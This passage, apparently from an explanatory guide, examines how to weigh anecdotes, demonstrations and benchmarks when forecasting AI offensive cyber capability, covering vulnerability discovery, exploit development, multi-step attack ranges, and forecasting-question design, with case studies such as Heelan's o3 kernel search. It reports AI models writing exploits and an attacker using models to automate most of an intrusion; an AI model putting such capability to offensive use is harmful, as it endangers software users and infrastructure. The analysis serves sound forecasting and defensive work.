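# Weighing anecdotes, demonstrations and benchmarks when forecasting AI offensive cyber capability

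## What AI vulnerability discovery is and what evidence exists about it

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models, chiefly large language models, to find software flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner did not permit. Security researchers have looked for such flaws for decades by reading code and running fuzzers, which automatically feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Language models now do some of this work as agents, which run commands, look at the results and choose the next step without waiting for a person. Software makers use the models to repair their products, but criminals and intelligence services can use them to break in, so forecasters want to know how good the models are and how fast they are improving.

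Forecasters' sources disagree. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced "a leap in these cyber skills". After the model reviewed the code of curl, a heavily audited library, curl's lead maintainer wrote "I see no evidence that this setup finds issues" to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had. Both statements appear in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. They conflict less than they seem to, because the review finds the clear leap in exploiting flaws, while the maintainer was writing about finding them.

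### The vocabulary, on an invented library program

Suppose a town library runs a program called Loanbook, which shows readers the books they have out. On one page, the programmers forgot to check who is asking, so a reader can see other people's loans. This missing check is a vulnerability. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and the missing check harms confidentiality. If the page only listed the loans in the wrong order, that would be an ordinary bug.

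An exploit is a working way to misuse a vulnerability. For Loanbook, an exploit would be a small script that fetches any reader's loans. The vulnerability exists even if nobody has written the script.

As long as Loanbook's makers do not know about the gap, it is a zero-day, so called because they have had zero days to repair it. NIST's *Zero Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards body, uses this sense, referring to attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities. The Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited in the wild before a patch (a published repair) was available, so Loanbook's gap would not qualify until somebody exploited it. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that the group counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. An AI company that announces zero-days from its own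 testing usually means the broad sense, so its count should not be compared directly with Google's.

A vulnerability can receive a CVE identifier, which marks its entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, once the software's makers learn of it and publish a fix. The software's own suppliers often assign these identifiers, and the scheme is voluntary. Under the CVE Program's rules, two conditions that cause trouble only in combination should count as one vulnerability. The catalogue therefore contains what people chose to report and publish, and counting its entries as separate vulnerabilities involves some judgment.

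Most entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. In current versions of the scale, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the US government's guide to these scores, warns that the system "is not a measure of risk". A score rates what a flaw could allow, without estimating whether anyone will use it. The database's staff score only the innate characteristics of a flaw, so Loanbook's gap gets the same number whether one library runs the program or ten thousand do. They also assume the worst where a supplier withholds details, so a flaw with no public details scores 10.0.

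### Four achievements that reports run together

A headline that AI "can hack" may refer to any of four things. The first is vulnerability discovery, such as noticing Loanbook's missing check. The second is exploit development, which means writing a script that uses the flaw. The third is a multi-step attack on a network. The Loanbook script gives an intruder only a list of library loans, so to reach the town's payroll they would have to move between machines, obtain further access and stay unnoticed. The fourth is harm, such as stolen data or a stopped service, which also requires an unprotected target and someone with a motive to attack it.

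AI models' skill at finding vulnerabilities and their skill at exploiting them did not advance together in early 2026. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, with a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own in the company's internal tests. A month later, the company described Mythos Preview as "in a different league" at that task. A forecaster who judged Opus 4.6's exploitation skill by its discovery skill would have greatly overestimated it in March. Assuming that the near-zero rate would continue would then have led to a large underestimate in April.

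Whole attacks add another difficulty because they involve many steps. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a cyber range (a simulated network for testing multi-step attacks) with 32 steps from first look to full takeover. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If every step succeeded 95% of the time, independently and without retries, an attempt would complete all 32 steps about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%. Real agents do retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that models can improve at every step for a long time while rarely completing a whole attack, until a small further gain in reliability looks like a sudden jump.

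Most tests of models' ability to find flaws let them read the source code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that such results do not reliably transfer to settings where attackers cannot see it. The 32-step range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

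The link between attack capability and harm is the weakest of all. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a co-author of the Epoch AI review, counts about 48,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025, about 4,000 of them critical. That year, the US government added around 240 vulnerabilities to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited, or one for roughly every 17 critical flaws published. The essay attributes the gap mostly to attackers' lack of time. If so, much faster exploit development would close it. The ratio is rough because the government list also includes older flaws and some with lower ratings.

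Discovering new vulnerabilities may add less to harm than it seems to, because most attacks do not need them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most cyberattacks target known vulnerabilities that companies have not yet patched. Those attackers would gain far more from a quick way to exploit last month's published flaws than from a thousand new zero-days. Anthropic put the cost of one group of its model's Windows exploits at roughly $2,000 each. Discovery can also reduce harm if defenders find the flaws first and users install the patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) notes that "discovery alone does not protect users". The LessWrong essay predicts that discovery will eventually favour defenders, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which each published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was.

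### Where the evidence comes from

Case reports and demonstrations come from the people who found the vulnerabilities. In a typical example, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models and in six hours found a critical flaw in a plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. Such a report can describe one success in detail, but it cannot show how many other beginners spent six hours and found nothing. Failed attempts rarely get written up, so published reports overrepresent successes, which statisticians call a selection effect.

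AI laboratories and security vendors see far more than outsiders do. They run models that nobody else has, at a scale nobody else pays for, and they know about their own failures. For example, only Anthropic could have produced its near-zero figure for Opus 4.6. But these companies also choose which results to publish, and they have products to sell.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, built by academics, companies and government institutes, on which every model faces the same problems and failures are recorded along with successes. Many consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, self-contained hacking puzzles that end when the solver retrieves a hidden string. Bengio and colleagues observe that most benchmarks test isolated skills and leave out the full attack. Benchmarks have been poorest for vulnerability discovery, the ability that has drawn the most headlines. In June 2026 Epoch AI could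 find only saturated benchmarks for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them, so it had to rely on vulnerability counts and reports from companies and maintainers.

Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, and other security professionals give testimony about which vulnerability reports turned out to be real and how much work it took to sort them from the rest. No laboratory can determine this on its own, but each person knows it only about their own project.

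Public records are the last of the five kinds of evidence. They comprise the CVE catalogue, the US list of exploited vulnerabilities, Google's yearly count and companies' incident reports. Together they cover more than any of the other four kinds and come closest to measuring harm, but they lag behind events and seldom establish whether AI played a part. Bengio and colleagues caution that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect help from AI or simply better detection.

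### How much a piece of evidence should count

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It enters the forecast through a rule that follows from the definition of conditional probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

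Suppose a gardener thinks a new fertiliser has a 20% chance of making pumpkins much heavier, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The seller then posts a photograph of one enormous pumpkin. The chance of seeing such a photograph is perhaps 90% if the fertiliser works and still about 60% if it does nothing, because one of hundreds of customers will grow a giant anyway and the seller will show that one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375, or a probability of 27%. Next, a neighbour plants ten pumpkins with the fertiliser and ten without, and the treated ones grow much heavier. The gardener would expect that result 80% of the time if the fertiliser works and 10% of the time if it does not, a ratio of 8. The odds rise to 0.375 × 8 = 3, or a probability of 75%.

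The photograph was the more striking of the two and moved the estimate by seven points. The dull trial moved it by 48.

We can multiply the two ratios only because the neighbour's trial was independent of the photograph. If the neighbour had just repeated the seller's story, the second ratio would have been 1. Likewise, if ten news articles are written from one press release, each article after the first has a ratio of 1. The ratio also depends on the claim being assessed. A model's success on a hard puzzle might have a ratio of 10 for the claim that it can develop exploits, but barely above 1 for the claim that cyberattacks will do more damage next year.

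### From student puzzles to major software, 2023 to December 2026

The AI Security Institute began tracking these abilities in 2023, at first by asking chat models questions. It reports that around the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Scores were similarly low on Cybench, a public set of professional-level CTF tasks. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, reports Cybench scores of 10% in early 2024 and below 25% for most models during the rest of that year.

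The rise in scores came in 2025. Before April, no model had solved any of the institute's expert-level puzzles. By November, the top Cybench score was 82%. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, which could not have appeared in models' training data, success went from near zero in the middle of the year to roughly 60%. Progress was uneven, though. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest and then solved nothing in a professional one.

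In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real programs, as well as some that nobody had planted. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening at critical decisions. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out entirely by itself.

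In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step range, and it solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Anthropic at first restricted the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the company's models had found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and operating systems and written patches for them.

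The case that reached the general public came in October. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reported two critical, decades-old vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70% of websites. Researchers had found them partly with an OpenAI model, and showing that an attacker could use them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps", according to the security company Wiz. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch was released, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counted 24 compromised firewalls. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that PHP's small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, which somewhat weakens the claim that AI found what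 people had missed for decades.

By November, OpenAI was reporting that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third were already under public discussion. On 4 December, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) described Anthropic's trial of four ways of hunting for logic bugs, which found bugs in macOS, Linux and the compiler for the programming language Rust. In a logic bug, the code runs exactly as written, but what was written is wrong, as with Loanbook's missing check.

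## Writing a question that evidence can answer

People who seem to disagree about AI and hacking are sometimes answering different questions. In spring 2026, some observers judged Mythos Preview barely better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, while others saw a large jump. Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to two versions of the model. The early internal version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Spending also confused the comparison. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, so the many vulnerabilities found afterward could reflect a better model or just more searching. The same results can suggest that the model finds more vulnerabilities but not that it finds more per dollar.

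*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting sites, recommends a test that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question is too loosely worded if even a clairvoyant could not say definitively whether the event happened. "AI is now dangerously good at hacking" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as good, and at which part of hacking.

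### What the wording has to fix

| To fix | Too loose | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "good at hacking" | finds vulnerabilities that nobody has pointed out to it |
| Targets | "real software" | current releases of twenty named programs |
| Budget | "cheaply" | at most $1,000 of model use per program, failed attempts included |
| Human help and tools | "autonomously" | nobody intervenes during a run; the tester publishes all the software around the model |
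| Access | "widely available" | any US customer can buy it without vetting, and the test uses the version on sale |
| Date | "soon" | the run takes place by 31 December 2027 |
| Who decides | "experts agree" | each program's maintainers, or a named referee if they do not reply |

The choice of target alone can determine the result. The curl library's maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code before Mythos Preview examined it, and the model found one low-severity vulnerability. Unaudited software would have had far more left to find. A question about network attacks should also state whether anyone is defending the network.

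Budgets matter because the price of an attempt varies widely between models and attackers can try again. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts the price of a full-length run on the institute's 32-step cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model (one that anyone can download). A hundred dollars therefore buys one attempt with the first or 84 with the second. Repeated attempts can make up for some of a model's weakness. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute and its US counterpart reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give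 a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one success.

The help a model receives is harder to specify, and even a hint can make a bug much easier to find. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the programming blog I've done some things, collected nine bugs that Mythos had found and first confirmed that Claude Opus could recognise each one when pointed straight at it. It then tested whether models could find the same bugs without being told where to look. The software around a model can matter as much as hints. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an index of AI attack ability from the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system of model and tools. According to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, in *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), Claude Sonnet scored 13 on the index by itself but performed about as well as Mythos, which scored 80, once the testers connected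 it to attack software. A question about Claude Sonnet would therefore have different answers with and without that software.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI broadly release a dedicated Cyber model to Trusted Access users* is a useful example of how a question can define access. Release to all approved users of OpenAI's vetting programme counts, but limited previews and invitation-only access do not.

A single word in a question can determine whether an event counts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the question specified "initial" release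 and the models had already been released.

Someone also has to judge the outcome, preferably someone chosen before the outcome is known. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter.

### The RAND question on critical infrastructure

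The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025. It concerned critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. A Yes required three things of the same attack:

- Attackers used AI in a substantial way. AI-written phishing messages were enough, as was credible reporting that called the attack "AI-enabled" or something similar.
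- A G20 government, a major security company or a comparable body attributed the attack to a state or a state-linked group. Suspected ties sufficed if the group was on an established list.
- The attack measurably disrupted energy, water, transport, health care, government services or other listed infrastructure. A two-hour outage, a forced shutdown or a loss above $1 million would do.

The rules excluded pure espionage, blocked attacks and attacks by ordinary criminals. They covered only the 19 individual member countries and gave Poland as an example of an excluded country. Over the six months, 67 forecasters made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the question resolved No.

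Ten days after the RAND question opened, attackers launched destructive attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. Electricity production continued, and security software blocked the attack on the heat and power plant. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that security companies already tracked. In August, five weeks after the question closed, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant and shut down its steam turbine, though customers still had heat.

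If Poland had been on the list, the turbine would probably have met the disruption condition, but only if the referee was willing to reopen the question in August. The AI condition would have caused a longer argument. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska suspected a language model had written the core of one destructive program, the one used against the manufacturer, but manufacturing was not on RAND's infrastructure list. A referee might have ruled Yes if they treated the campaign as a single attack, but would have ruled No if they treated it as several.

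RAND's background text cites a survey in which half the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations reported facing an AI-powered attack within a year. That is compatible with the 4% forecast, because an organisation can face an attack that causes no disruption and has no state behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a qualifying state-linked disruption was 80% likely, and that if one occurred there was a 5% chance of anyone credibly reporting substantial AI use in it. The forecast would then be 4%, and making the disruption certain would raise it only to 5%. On these numbers, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether investigators notice AI use and publish the fact, so it is a poor measure of what AI can do.

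The headline also implied a higher bar than the rules set, since few readers would call a two-hour outage "significant disruption" to a country's infrastructure. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* tells reviewers to look for this mismatch. Other questions set much higher bars. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), on Metaculus, required a loss a thousand times RAND's threshold and wide attribution to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The crowd gave it 1%, and it resolved No. A question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covered Russian government attacks on energy or transport in any NATO country, including Poland, but required physical damage or casualties. It did not mention AI, and the crowd was at 6% in early December 2025.

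Forecasters learn little when a yes-or-no question about a rare event resolves No. A forecaster who said 1% gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, and one who said 10% gave it 0.90, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams prefers mid-range quantitative questions to yes-or-no questions about rare events, and this small ratio is a good reason to agree.

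### The Manifold question on Mythos

In *Stephen Casper*, a question named after an AI safety researcher, users of the prediction market Manifold trade on whether an AI system about as good at hacking as Mythos will be "widely available" by the end of 2026. The market stood at 90% on 17 June 2026. It resolves Yes if "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus" widely recognise a publicly or commercially available system as comparable to Mythos as of April 2026. Without a clear consensus, the resolution depends on the "preponderance of evidence". According to a note under the question's description, AI generated the description and users should verify everything in it.

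The first problem is the word "comparable", because two models can be close on one test and far apart on another. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the range's 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview in April, and finished once in ten attempts, against three times for Mythos Preview. Those results might count as comparable. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any commands the attacker chooses, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was "significantly below" those models. Results for the leading closed models also vary by test. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over UK AISI's simulated network,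 yet the first ranking by the consultancy Booz Allen, since revised, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 46 points and Mythos 80.

"Widely available" is no clearer. Four publicly released closed models had completed the range by the summer, but the testers had switched off safeguards that are on in the public versions. Manifold's wording requires only access through an API, a licence or an open-source release, so whoever resolves the market must decide whether a model counts as available if customers can buy it but cannot use the ability in question.

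The experts disagree, so that person cannot simply follow them either. In June, the commentator Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the capability could no longer be controlled, but conceded that open-weight models could not yet run fully automated campaigns. A month later, Epoch AI wrote that open-weight models still lacked the relevant level of ability. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag do not settle the question either. UK AISI estimated 4 to 7 months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later estimated 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. If the lag is seven months, counting from April, an open-weight match would arrive in November, just in time. But UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat a jump as large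 as Mythos Preview's.

So the 90% reflects both what traders expect of the technology and how they expect one person, the resolver, to interpret two adjectives. A trader who doubted that any open-weight model would catch up could still buy Yes, expecting the resolver to accept a closed model with safeguards.

Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* avoided most of these problems. It required a model to match Mythos Preview's published scores on at least three of five named benchmarks, on official leaderboards, and to be available to US users without a waitlist. The rules also covered benchmarks that shut down. However, all five benchmarks measure programming, so the market has clear resolution criteria but doesn't measure offensive cyber capability.

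### Three questions in place of one claim

"AI is now dangerously good at hacking" contains at least three claims that could turn out differently. The first is about discovery at a fixed cost:

> In 2027, will a model that any US customer can buy without vetting find at least ten vulnerabilities in current releases of twenty listed open-source programs? The model must work without human help during the runs, and its use may cost at most $20,000 in total. A vulnerability counts only if the program's maintainers accept it by 31 March 2028.

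The best evidence here is a test with a fixed budget, together with maintainers' records of which reports they accepted. Public vulnerability counts are weak evidence because nobody holds spending constant. If the question waits for a published result, developers whose models fail may not publish, so the question could resolve Yes or lapse but hardly ever resolve No. The forecaster should therefore arrange in advance for someone to run the test and publish the result.

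Exploit development already has a suitable yardstick:

> By 31 December 2027, will UK AISI or CAISI publish a result in which an open-weight model achieves arbitrary code execution on at least 20 of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, given one attempt at each under the benchmark's standard settings?

Benchmark trends and the lag between open and closed models are direct evidence on this question. Laboratory reports help show what the best closed models can do. A single impressive exploit adds little because the threshold requires reliability. The question's weak point is that the 41 vulnerabilities are public, so a developer could train a model on their solutions.

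The third is about real attacks:

> Will any cyberattack that begins in 2027 interrupt a hospital, power, water or transport service in any country for at least 24 hours, and will the victim or a national cybersecurity agency state by 31 December 2028 that an AI model found or exploited a vulnerability used in the attack?

AI-written phishing alone is no longer enough for a Yes, and the extra year allows for late disclosures like the Polish one. The main evidence is incident reports and how often such outages have happened in the past. Benchmark scores are relevant only under a long chain of assumptions about attackers and defences. The answer still depends on investigators detecting the use of AI, so a No would be weak evidence that AI played no part.

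### Clean questions and important ones

A benchmark question, such as Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, resolves from a published number, but few people outside the field care about that number. Many more people care about the outcome in a question from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But that question can't resolve No until the end of 2050, and people may disagree about whether AI drove the event.

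Official statistics on harm measure real damage and can settle a forecasting question, but they may not track offensive cyber capability. The institute also asked experts to forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many respondents expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised fraud, to drive the losses, and losses from deception could double without any model getting better at finding or exploiting a vulnerability.

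Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend a portfolio of questions with offsetting weaknesses. They want each short-term indicator in the portfolio to correlate strongly with the long-term outcome and weakly with the other indicators. Five exploit benchmarks that rise together would provide little more information than one.

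A forecaster can estimate an indicator's relevance before it resolves. Suppose they give the real-attack question a 30% chance of resolving Yes if the ExploitBench question resolves Yes and 20% if it resolves No, and think the two benchmark results equally likely. Their forecast for real attacks is now 25%, and the benchmark result will move it five percentage points up or down. If both conditional forecasts were 25%, the result would not change their forecast for attacks, though the benchmark question might still be worth asking to learn about exploit development.

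## Reading single case reports and demonstrations

A case report is often the first evidence a forecaster sees of a new ability. Even if every detail is true, the report is subject to a selection effect, because its author may have tried several models on several programs, many times over, before the attempt that worked. Readers therefore see a success whether the model succeeds often or rarely.

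### The arithmetic of unreported attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of finding a vulnerability in one run, and that runs are independent. It fails in a single run with probability 1 − p, and in all of N runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The table compares a weak system, which finds a flaw in 1% of runs, with a strong one, which finds a flaw in 10%. It shows how likely each is to find at least one flaw, and the likelihood ratio by which the bare report "it found a flaw" favours the strong system.

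| Runs | Weak system | Strong system | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 6.8 |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

A forecaster who began at 50% for the strong system, and who knows that somebody made 100 runs, should move only to 61%.

Suppose the researcher adds that the 100 runs produced exactly one find. The weak system produces that result with probability 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 37%, and the strong one with probability 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ ≈ 0.03%. The ratio is now over 1,000 in favour of the weak system, and the forecaster's probability that the system is strong falls from 50% to below 0.1%. The ratio would be the same if the researcher had kept going until the first find and it came on the hundredth run, because both probabilities would only lose the factor of 100.

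Readers therefore need to know the total number of attempts, N, which the author of a report may not know. If 100 teams make one run each and one succeeds, that team can truthfully write that the model found a flaw on the first try. N has to include every attempt, by any team, that would have led to a similar report if it had succeeded. Runs are also less uniform than the formula assumes, since a model may find one flaw half the time and never find another.

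### Heelan's search of the Linux kernel

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found an unknown vulnerability in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. As far as he knew, nobody had publicly described a language model finding a flaw of that type before. He also published his failed attempts, so readers can calculate how often the model succeeded.

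Heelan began with a different flaw in the same component, one he had found by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and ran it 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and he counted 28 false positives. (These counts add up to 102 rather than 100, and he does not explain why.) Someone who did not already know about the flaw would have had 36 bug reports to check, of which 8 were right.

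Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the same flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan called o3's result a two- to threefold improvement, but its lead of five percentage points over Sonnet 3.7 has a standard error of about three, so luck could account for much of it. Sonnet 3.5 may still be able to find the flaw, since a model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

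Heelan had made the task easier by telling the model what type of flaw to look for and including only the surrounding code a reader would need to understand the known flaw. When he widened the selection to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100. He came across the new flaw in the output of the other runs. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

The wider test is a fairer guide to discovery because nobody had trimmed the code to fit the new flaw, although Heelan had picked a component in which he had already been finding vulnerabilities. One hit in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so even this unusually open report gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

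The flaw was real. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899*, from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, links to the kernel's fixes. The hit rate also understates the model's usefulness. When Heelan read the new report, he realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, and that o3 had identified the problem in some of its earlier runs.

### The same kind of result in 2026

By November 2026, when OpenAI was counting the Linux kernel issues its model had found in the hundreds, one more from 100 runs would hardly have been news. Heelan's next experiment shows how quickly the standard moved. In January, Heelan (2026) turned to exploit development in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The target was a vulnerability that an agent he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Agents based on Opus 4.5 and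 GPT-5.2 then wrote more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios of varying difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Each agent had ten runs, and a full-length Opus run cost about $30. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasted his open methods with "Trust me, bro" reports. Heelan cautioned that the JavaScript programs inside Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS.

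In July, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) described a much harder target. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found a way to take over websites running WordPress in its standard configuration, for about $25. (RCE, remote code execution, means that an outsider can run their own programs on the server.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* quotes the researcher as saying that nobody could have done the work in ten hours without AI, which may well be right. Two other groups reproduced the exploit, which confirms that the vulnerability was real. Neither the researcher's claim nor the reproductions show how often the model would find the vulnerability again.

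anchor.host's *How I uncovered an unauthenticated Elementor Pro RCE* gives some information about the success rate. The man who wrote it runs a WordPress hosting company and tried to copy the method. He used up several weeks' worth of model allowance in a few days and got plenty of medium-severity findings, but almost none that both survived a working test and seemed worth a reward. After he switched to widely used commercial plugins (add-ons for WordPress) and to Claude Opus 4.8, a session of about two hours produced a critical vulnerability. A bounty programme paid him $15,600 before discovering that someone else had reported it first. If he had written only about those two hours, readers would have seen one success in one attempt.

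### A reporter's first vulnerability

Greg Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who found a plugin flaw in six hours with two free models, chose his target deliberately. He wanted software in what he called a "Goldilocks zone", meaning that people use it but experts have searched it less thoroughly than Linux. Google's Gemini steered him towards plugins that manage files, and he settled on one called WPIDE.

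The technical report *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (Otto, 2026) adds that the flaw was left over from an incomplete fix for a vulnerability published in July. Recently patched code is a promising place to look for flaws. This one scored 8.8, which is high severity, although CyberScoop's summary called it critical, and an attacker can exploit it only through a logged-in administrator. The confirmation is very strong. An outside security company validated the report within a day, and the plugin's developers released a fix nine days after the report was submitted, crediting the researcher who reported the flaw.

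Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) gives some idea of how many other people were trying to find such vulnerabilities. Wordfence pays researchers for WordPress vulnerabilities, and its submissions rose by 453% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of reports in which researchers said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66% in about four months. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) says that by July the company's own AI tool had found 202 vulnerabilities and was finding several more a day. Another AI-assisted find in a plugin is therefore unremarkable, and Otto's report is notable because a beginner made the find.

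Suppose one forecaster thinks that free models give a beginner a 1 in 3 chance of finding such a flaw in a day, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 50. If Otto's was the only attempt that could have become an article, his success favours the first view by a ratio of about 17. If 100 beginners tried and only a success would have been reported, the ratio falls to 1.15, because the second forecaster would also expect at least one success with a probability of 87%. A journalist who sets out to write up an experiment is probably closer to the first case. He could have published a failure too, though it would have made a less appealing article, so a ratio of about 5 seems fair.

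Otto concludes that for many classes of bugs, "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". One success on a target chosen because it looked promising supports a narrower claim, that the barrier is low for similar flaws in similar plugins.

### XBOW's rise on the HackerOne leaderboard

HackerOne is a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for money. In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI system had reached the top of the platform's US ranking. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) added that the system had ranked first in the world for the second quarter.

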